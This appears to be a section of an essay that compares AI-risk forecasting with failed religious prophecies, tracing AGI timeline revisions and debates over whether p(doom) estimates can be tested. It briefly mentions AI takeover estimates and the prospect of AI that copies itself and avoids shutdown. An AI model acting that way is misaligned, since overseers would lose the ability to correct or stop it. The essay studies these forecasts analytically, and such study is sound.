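| Condition | Good: ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Yudkowsky: nanotechnology by about 2010 | Yudkowsky: transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep conviction | Doubtful. He claimed only that it was more likely than not. | Strong about the danger, weaker about the year | Strong in 2001. What he still expected by 2010 is unclear. |
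| Commitment that is hard to undo | None known | Yes for Yudkowsky, who built a career on it. Unknown for his readers. | Yes for Yudkowsky. Unknown for most supporters. |
| Specific enough to refute | Yes | Partly. He spread his probabilities over many years. | Partly. The range covered fifteen years. |
| Undeniable evidence of failure | Yes | Yes by 2020, but no single day settled it | Yes by 2020, long after attention had moved elsewhere |
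| Support of fellow believers | No organised group | Yes, mostly online | Yes, mostly online |

The clearest difference is that the AI predictions had no definite moment of failure. Charles Laughead knew at midnight that the saucer hadn't arrived on time. A singularitarian in 2010 who had a 50% forecast for nanotechnology and saw none could reasonably wait a few more years. An AI prediction can also come true late, as Turing's did, whereas Martin's prophecy of a flood depended entirely on its date.

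Commitment was probably weaker too, at least among ordinary supporters. Yudkowsky wrote that he meant to spend his life on the singularity, but he didn't want others to suffer for it. He thought the institute should pay its full-time workers if it could, and that people didn't need to make sacrifices to prove their altruism. He wanted to keep volunteers' willpower in reserve. We don't know how many supporters gave up jobs or savings anyway.

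These cases don't refute Festinger's theory, which makes no prediction about them. They also don't show that AI communities handle failure well, because few people had staked much on the dates, and forgetting them took little intellectual honesty.

### Why survival counts both ways

The community around Yudkowsky survived and grew after his early predicted dates passed. Critics can cite this as evidence that it is a prophecy group, since Festinger famously argued that believers carry on and recruit harder after a prophecy fails. But if Kelly is right that groups usually collapse after a failed prophecy, the community's survival makes it look less like a prophecy group.

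The survival rate we assume for prophecy groups can change the conclusion, as some invented figures show. Suppose we initially think a community is equally likely to be a prophecy group or an ordinary association of people with a shared interest, and that half of ordinary associations last ten years after a bad forecast. If 80% of prophecy groups last that long, the community's survival raises the probability that it is a prophecy group from 50% to about 62% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.5)). If only 20% do, its survival lowers that probability to about 29% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5)).

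Nobody knows what percentage of groups survive a failed prediction, so an AI community's survival is weak evidence for or against the claim that it resembles a millenarian movement. Survivorship bias is also a problem, since we hear much less about 1990s technology clubs that set a date and dissolved than about groups that lasted.

The evidence on growth has the same problem. Festinger predicted more recruiting after a failed prediction, and the AI risk community did gain members after 2010. But AI also became much more capable over the same period, which would have attracted people even if no one was recruiting to cope with disappointment. To separate the two explanations, we'd need a date that many members had publicly committed themselves to, and recruitment figures from just before and after it. No date that passed before 2020 comes close to meeting these conditions.

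## Forecasts that moved closer after 2020

After 2020, forecasts of AGI mostly moved to earlier dates, in one case by more than a decade over fifteen months. By contrast, prophetic groups that outlive a failed date often set a later one.

We can compare forecasts by how many years the predicted date moves per calendar year. Someone who says every January that AI is twenty years away moves the date one year later each year. Kurzweil's rate is zero because his date has stayed at 2029. The roboticist Hans Moravec postponed his date, as critics expect a prophet to do. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040, a slip of 2.7 years per calendar year (30 ÷ 11).

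### How far the dates moved

The research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from October 2023 and compares them with earlier rounds of the survey. Researchers gave very different answers to the similar-sounding question of when machines would be able to do every *job* better and more cheaply.

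Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. One of its questions is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass tests such as the math section of a college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another is about "general AI", with harder tests that include robotics. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the early history of the first question, and the later medians are those shown on Metaculus in mid-2026.

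| Forecast | Period | Expected date | Movement per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, every task | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 0.2 years earlier |
| Researchers, every task | mid-2022 to October 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 10 years earlier |
| Researchers, every job | 2016 to 2022 | 2136 to 2164 | 4.7 years later |
| Researchers, every job | mid-2022 to October 2023 | 2164 to 2116 | 38 years earlier |
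| Metaculus, weakly general AI | early 2020 to mid-2026 | 2050 to September 2027 | about 3.5 years earlier |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2020 to December 2024 | about 2070 to 2031 | 8 or 9 years earlier |
| Metaculus, general AI | December 2024 to February 2026 | 2031 to April 2033 | about 1.5 years later |
| Metaculus, general AI | February to mid-2026 | April 2033 to November 2030 | 2.4 years earlier within a few months |

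The researchers' predicted date for machines that can do every task was 38 years away in 2022 and 24 years away in 2023. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI is always predicted to be the same number of years away.

The direction of these shifts is more reliable than their exact size. A 70-year gap between "every task" and "every job" suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Answers also depended on wording. In 2023, people asked to name the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away on average, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. But the questions and their wording stayed much the same between 2022 and 2023, so wording can't explain why the answers moved.

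The researchers' expectations about particular tasks changed much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. The researchers therefore brought their overall forecast forward by 13 years without finding that AI was beating all their earlier predictions. Perhaps the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed how they felt about AI overall more than what they thought about particular tasks.

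One Metaculus date has also passed. At the time of The Decoder's article, the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before. In mid-2026 the question was still open and the median was September 2027. This twenty-month delay is small compared with the earlier shift, which had brought the date forward by nearly seventeen years. Because January 2026 was a median, the forecast had given about even odds that weakly general AI would arrive later than that.

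### The authors of *AI 2027*

Survey medians can move because different people answer, so it is useful to follow a few named forecasters. No team has published more of its changes of mind than the one behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). This scenario describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one more hopeful than the other. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleague Eli Lifland was a forecaster with an unusually good record in competitions. Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable.

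The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' *mode*, the single most likely year. Their *medians*, the dates by which they gave a 50% chance, were later. If someone gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and the rest in later years, the mode is 2027, but the running total passes 50% only in 2029. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so readers who took the title for a firm prediction were mistaken, though understandably. Lifland was still a little imprecise about this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he said one could debate whether "most likely" meant the median or the mode.

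The team has featured several milestones, and a reader has to keep them apart:

- An *Automated Coder* can do all of an AI company's programming. The company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. (The 2025 scenario used a similar milestone, the "superhuman coder".)
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. The company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best researchers with no AI.
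- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team means this when it writes "AGI".
- *Artificial superintelligence* exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

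Then both men's dates moved later. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI went from 2027 to December 2030. Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026. Viewed alone, the changes in 2025 would have looked like an ordinary case of a prophet postponing the predicted end.

The forecasters said the change came more from correcting their model than from new evidence. Their earlier model had assumed that AI would speed up AI research considerably even before it could do all the coding. Correcting this and other problems moved their forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Kokotajlo admitted that the model conflicted with his own feeling that the milestone could not be more than five years off, but he mostly went with the model.

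Newspaper coverage of the delay was unkind. *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The team correctly complained that several papers had exaggerated the delay by comparing the old mode with a new median, but the medians had also moved later.

In the summer of 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that timelines of two to three years "don't even pass the sniff test", a passage he repeats in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. *MIT Technology Review* prepared a set of articles on correcting the hype. For one of them, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and others. He introduced the piece on his own site as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which begins, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." The AI Futures Project said it still believed, as it had in April, that superintelligence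 might come soon and that people should prepare.

That fits the prediction for a partial likeness rather well, since people remained just as urgent when the dates changed. But the same behaviour can be sensible. A town that expects a flood in three years and then learns it has five should keep building its flood wall.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The best score on one coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication (21 ÷ 0.65 and 33 ÷ 0.65), or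 from late 2027 to mid-2029. Other ways of averaging gave paces from 58% to 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they published a spreadsheet of the predictions so that others could grade it too.

The dates then came forward again, three times in eight months.

| When | Milestone featured | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
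| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | in 2027 | in 2027 |

The April change rested largely on tests by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the coding tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The time horizon had once doubled every seven months, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on LessWrong, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also adopted faster trends. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. This was a judgment, and it would have made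 his date earlier even if the trend had not changed.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at the leading companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a speed of 20x. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method forecast an Automated Coder in May 2028. His overall median was a few months earlier. By then the team thought progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

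### METR's estimate and the November forecast

From August to October 2026, a few METR staff worked inside Anthropic to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, about fifteen interviews, and access to internal data. On Anthropic's own index of many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

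The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of what its staff found most informative.

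Even so, a doubling implies a much larger speed-up in research labour, as Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress, so researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and its growth hasn't sped up either. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, she guesses that the speed-up in labour is now about ten times. If that continues to compound, she writes, naive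 extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

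The team's published model shows that the news was a real surprise, though a critic could suspect that the team, mocked after letting its famous year slip, had found a reason to restore it. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup the team inferred from METR's figures. The team acknowledged this and admitted that it couldn't yet explain why the model had been wrong. It had rushed the post out and warned that it might contain errors. Its various methods for the new forecast gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

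### Why the dates moved

Progress in AI explains a good part of the shift toward earlier dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by models that reason step by step before answering. Forecasters also moved to later dates in 2025, when some results disappointed, which they would not have done if they took all news as favorable. Metaculus forecasts moved later and then earlier at about the same times as the *AI 2027* team's.

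The best evidence for this explanation comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, because he said in advance what would change his mind and so can't easily be accused of inventing a reason afterwards. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), he thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast. If he came to believe it, he wrote, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would drop from four years away to about 1.3, and he expected such a speed-up to make AI progress 1.75 times faster. Seven months later, METR reported something close to that.

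Herding certainly played some part. Lifland brought his median forward from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he recalls doing so at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, though he doesn't remember the other reasons. Forecasters also copied one another when lengthening their timelines. Kokotajlo announced his longer median in August 2025 after a conversation with Greenblatt.

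Herding explains the shorter forecasts of November 2026 less well, because many forecasters had expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But the reactions to METR's report were far from independent. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with her post, and the *AI 2027* team called the report its biggest single source. If several people shorten their timelines after reading the same report, their forecasts are not independent evidence.

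In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asked with some irritation what people had expected METR to find, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. If he is right, forecasters should have updated earlier, because a foreseeable change of mind should happen at once. He also thought some of them were now overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

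Selection could shift a group's median even if no individual changed their mind. Metaculus had about 20 people forecasting weakly general AI at the start and 747 by the time of The Decoder's article, so the later median comes largely from newcomers, who may have joined because they were excited about AI. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people in AI safety were selected for short timelines, so he discounted their views. Selection can't explain why his own date later moved by 29 years, or why Kokotajlo's moved by 43. But it may explain why we are following these two, since a forecaster who had stayed at 2060 would not have written *AI 2027*.

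AI companies have an obvious incentive to say that AGI is close, since it attracts investors. Marcus argues that such talk has made them far more powerful than they deserve to be. Anthropic had predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, expected this prediction to be clearly wrong by mid-2027.

Anthropic's public statements about AI accelerating its research erred toward caution. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version of the same document described a doubling as plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic had its own reason for caution, because its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold.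 METR took no payment for its assessment. An early date brings the *AI 2027* forecasters attention, but so would a dramatic retraction, and in 2025 they got mostly ridicule for moving their date back.

Kokotajlo's median forecast fell from 2050 to 2030 between early and late 2020, but some of that drop may come from a change in what he was forecasting. The earlier figure is Lifland's rough reconstruction from a forecast of human-level machine intelligence, in which Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance by 2040. The later one is Kokotajlo's own statement of a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. He thought humanity could pass that point before AI matched people at everything. His 2023 forecast was for a third event, when AI could do 99% of remote jobs.

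In November 2026, by contrast, the change of milestone made the shortening look smaller than it was. The team switched from forecasting an Automated Coder to forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to do everything an Automated Coder does and more, and still gave an earlier date. The wording of the AI Impacts questions stayed the same from wave to wave.

### Outsiders with later dates

Many informed people outside this circle expect to wait much longer. The conference researchers' date for machines that can do every task is 2047, more than thirteen years later than the dates Kokotajlo (roughly mid-2029) and Lifland (roughly mid-2033) gave in April 2026 for top-expert AI. The researchers also expected slower progress afterwards. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession within two years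 of that point. By contrast, in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

Different definitions may account for part of the gap, because the survey question covered every task, including physical work, while the team's milestone covers only cognitive tasks. The survey also dates from October 2023, three years before METR's report, and the same researchers might give earlier dates today. If they read the report and still said 2047, the idea that forecasts simply follow the evidence would be harder to defend, because two informed groups would have drawn very different conclusions from the same evidence.

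People who build the technology tend to expect it sooner. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project noted that the boldest forecasts came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave dates such as 2027 and 2028. Their staff may know about unreleased models, the companies may attract believers, or people may find it easier to believe in a future they are paid to build. It isn't possible to tell from the dates alone which of these matters most.

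### Prophets who brought the date forward

Moving a forecast closer does not clearly distinguish AI risk communities from millenarian groups, because at least one such group did the same. Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, first predicted Armageddon near the end of the 1990s, then moved it up to the middle of the decade as his group came into conflict with the outside world. In 1995 his followers released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

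Asahara's case also shows a flaw in the comparison. Groups such as Jensen's postponed because their dates had passed, and a group whose date is still ahead has no need to. Most of the AI forecasts in these series concern years that have not come yet, so a better comparison is with the Millerites in 1842, before their prediction failed. It would have been normal for a Millerite to grow more excited as 1843 approached.

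Unlike Asahara's forecasts, the AI forecasts moved in the same direction as those of people with no tie to the group. Thousands of conference researchers brought their date forward by 13 years, though they still expected a much longer wait than Kokotajlo did. No comparable group of outsiders brought Armageddon forward in 1994. The *AI 2027* team also publicly moved its dates later before any of them had passed, and gave reasons that other people could check. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that no evidence could change. The group may still exaggerate, or its members may make one another more alarmed, because such people can move in the right direction in response to evidence and still go too far.

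The November forecast will be a better test than any earlier one, but its result may be hard to interpret. The company that first builds a Superhuman AI Researcher might not tell anyone. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but its authors are asking governments and companies to do so. If 2028 begins without such a system after even a modest slowdown, they could say, perhaps correctly, that the slowdown prevented it. Elizabeth Clare Prophet made a similar claim about the missiles.

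## Forecasts that give a probability and no date

Many people in the AI risk community give a probability of catastrophe, or say that it could come soon, without naming a year. Critics object that nothing could prove such a forecast wrong. Vagueness has helped prophets such as John Wroe, who never gave a date for the return of Joanna Southcott's promised child.

*The Problem* (2024), from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that AI more capable than any human could come soon but gives no date. The institute writes that it would be uncomfortable ruling out such AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Its absence until the mid-2040s would therefore count only weakly against the forecast. The institute also predicts catastrophe only if somebody builds such AI, so years in which nobody does can't count against that prediction.

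### The charge that nobody can check p(doom)

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, but AI has never wiped out a species like ours. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory exists for losing control of a superintelligence. The forecasts therefore rest on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

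They also argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show that someone can forecast rare disasters accurately. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never reported anything below 1%, she would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet by their calculation, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to reliably score higher under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. A community could therefore exaggerate rare disasters indefinitely without this showing in its scores.

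Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who find AI terrifying are more likely to join the field, and that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. This part of their argument is the closest to the comparison with millenarian groups, but they offer no measurements to support it.

They object to governments using these numbers, but they largely agree with Scott Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. One reader asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

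Defenders of p(doom) reply that a number is the honest way to state uncertainty, and that someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone but has no idea when would mislead people by naming a year. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus answers Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities let others track who predicts well. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that the estimates have little evidence behind them and that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but he recommends ways to express uncertainty without a probability.

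The defenders are right about honesty, but an honest forecast can still be impossible to test. Some of these numbers may also not be meant as precise forecasts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If a researcher means "I really don't know", we shouldn't expect her number to change the way a calculated probability would.

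### What a quiet decade can show

Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% and Ben puts it at 1%. Anna therefore gives a 90% chance of no catastrophe, and Ben gives 99%. If the decade passes without one, the odds favoring Anna's forecast over Ben's fall to about 0.91 times what they were (0.90 ÷ 0.99). Someone who trusted them equally at the start should then put 48% on Anna and 52% on Ben. If they repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take about 24 decades without a catastrophe for the odds to reach ten to one against Anna.

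A catastrophe would shift the odds in Anna's favour by a factor of ten (0.10 ÷ 0.01). But if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to count it as evidence for Anna's forecast or against Ben's. Living people can only score the two forecasts on the fact that extinction has not happened.

Anna should also update her own forecast as quiet years pass. If she spread her 10% evenly, she gave each year one percentage point. After five quiet years, five points remain. Her forecast for the other five years should be those five points divided by the 95% chance she gave to five quiet years, or about 5.3% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If she still says 10%, she needs a reason, such as faster progress in AI than she expected.

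She could also keep her 10% without new evidence. If she had put all of it in the last two years of the decade, five quiet years would give her no reason to change it. Or she might always mean "the next ten years", counted from the day she is asked. A seismologist who thinks an earthquake is equally likely every year can give the same answer each time. So a p(doom) that never falls doesn't prove that the person who holds it ignores evidence. But someone who never said how the risk was spread over the years can choose whichever explanation suits them afterwards.

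Bets are an obvious test, but a person who bets on extinction can't collect. The parties can instead reverse the payments. The sceptic pays now, and the worried person repays more later if they are both still alive. The economists who offered money to Harold Camping's followers did much the same. Ignoring interest, Anna would break even if she took $100 now and owed $111 in ten years (100 ÷ 0.90), and Ben would want at least $101 (100 ÷ 0.99). Ten years of interest would be much larger than that $10 difference. Someone who put the risk at 90% could accept a debt of $1,000, so a bet can identify people who are nearly certain, but it can barely distinguish an estimate of 10% from one of 1%.

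Predictions about what AI will be able to do along the way are much easier to score. The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions. A METR employee had expected AI agents at the end of 2026 to fail about half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. Early that year, the same person published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* and called that forecast no longer very plausible. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research defined the prediction precisely enough to be proved false and gave it about a 6% chance. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had also said what to expect before then.

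Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting milestones but warn about how they are defined. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question only required good results on graduate exams, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy.

### The tournament and its sequel

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting and debate, with incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Few people changed their minds during that time. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI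 by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The clearest finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. That one result multiplies the odds by 3.7 in the experts' favour (8.6 ÷ 2.3), while shifting the odds between Anna and Ben that far would take about fourteen quiet decades.

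The Olympiad result, however, is much better evidence of who understood the pace of AI than of who understood its dangers. Across all 38 questions, which included clean energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that recent trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about any long-term risk.

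This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that we can't use track records to decide whose p(doom) to believe. But they also wrote that if we give weight to anyone's numbers, it should be those of forecasting experts. That advice now looks weak, because the superforecasters showed no overall advantage and did worse on AI. The next questions resolve in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

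The institute then studied why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues spent eight weeks in 2023 with eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven worried experts. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, paid for the study, and its staff and other effective altruists suggested the worried participants. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

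Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also expected powerful AI, giving a probability of roughly 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both sides for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The worried participants said they would be less worried if nobody found such abilities by 2030, which is direct evidence against the charge that nothing could reassure them. But the effect would be small. On average, the researchers expected an answer to narrow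 the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Much of the remaining disagreement was a difference in outlook. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory. The worried participants reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly argue that disagreement about whether AI will transform society is mainly disagreement about how history and technology work.

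*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least worried were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. This is hard to interpret, because reading about AI safety may make people worry more, or people who find the subject silly may not bother to read about it. Only about one in ten of the experts Field approached replied.

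For both the worried group and the sceptics, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though it could also be conformity. Since both groups showed this pattern, it isn't evidence that the worried group is a sect.

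### The near dates of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". The Nairobi Law Monthly reports that he also called the risk from existing models low and worried about what later ones might do. Most of the probability he gave must therefore fall in the later years, so a 2027 without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against his forecast.

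Other prominent figures have given similar numbers for different events. Hinton has put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and gives no date.

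Two estimates in November covered a much shorter period, the next year. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within that time, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in something like a major war. Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time if nobody slowed down. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems being in charge, with any person who wanted to stop them as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military.

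These forecasts are easier to test than most, partly because survivors could recognize a war or a takeover, but even more because the forecasts cover a short period. Each year without the predicted event multiplies the odds favoring Shlegeris's 20% over a rival's 1% by 0.81 (0.80 ÷ 0.99). If both repeated their numbers every year, ten such years would shift the odds against him by a factor of about eight. For Anna and Ben, the same shift would take more than two centuries.

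Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, found the tone of these statements stranger than the numbers. He wrote that believing in such a risk would drive him out of his mind, whereas the researchers wrote careful, qualified posts about it. He thought they had trained themselves to stay calm and that this made their sincerity hard for outsiders to believe, though he didn't accuse them of lying.

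Not everyone accepted the near dates. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) endorsed METR's findings about faster research at Anthropic, but then argued that people were reading too much into them. He pointed out that the findings concern the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to superintelligence. Mowshowitz took the near dates more seriously, but warned that a plan that fails if 2027 passes uneventfully is a bad plan.

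### Do the numbers fall when quiet years pass?

There seems to be no long record of how the same members' p(doom) changed from year to year, although there is one for some members' timelines. In the eight-week study, six of the eleven worried participants lowered their p(doom). Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three were responding to political events, and eight weeks is far too short to show how p(doom) changes over years when little happens.

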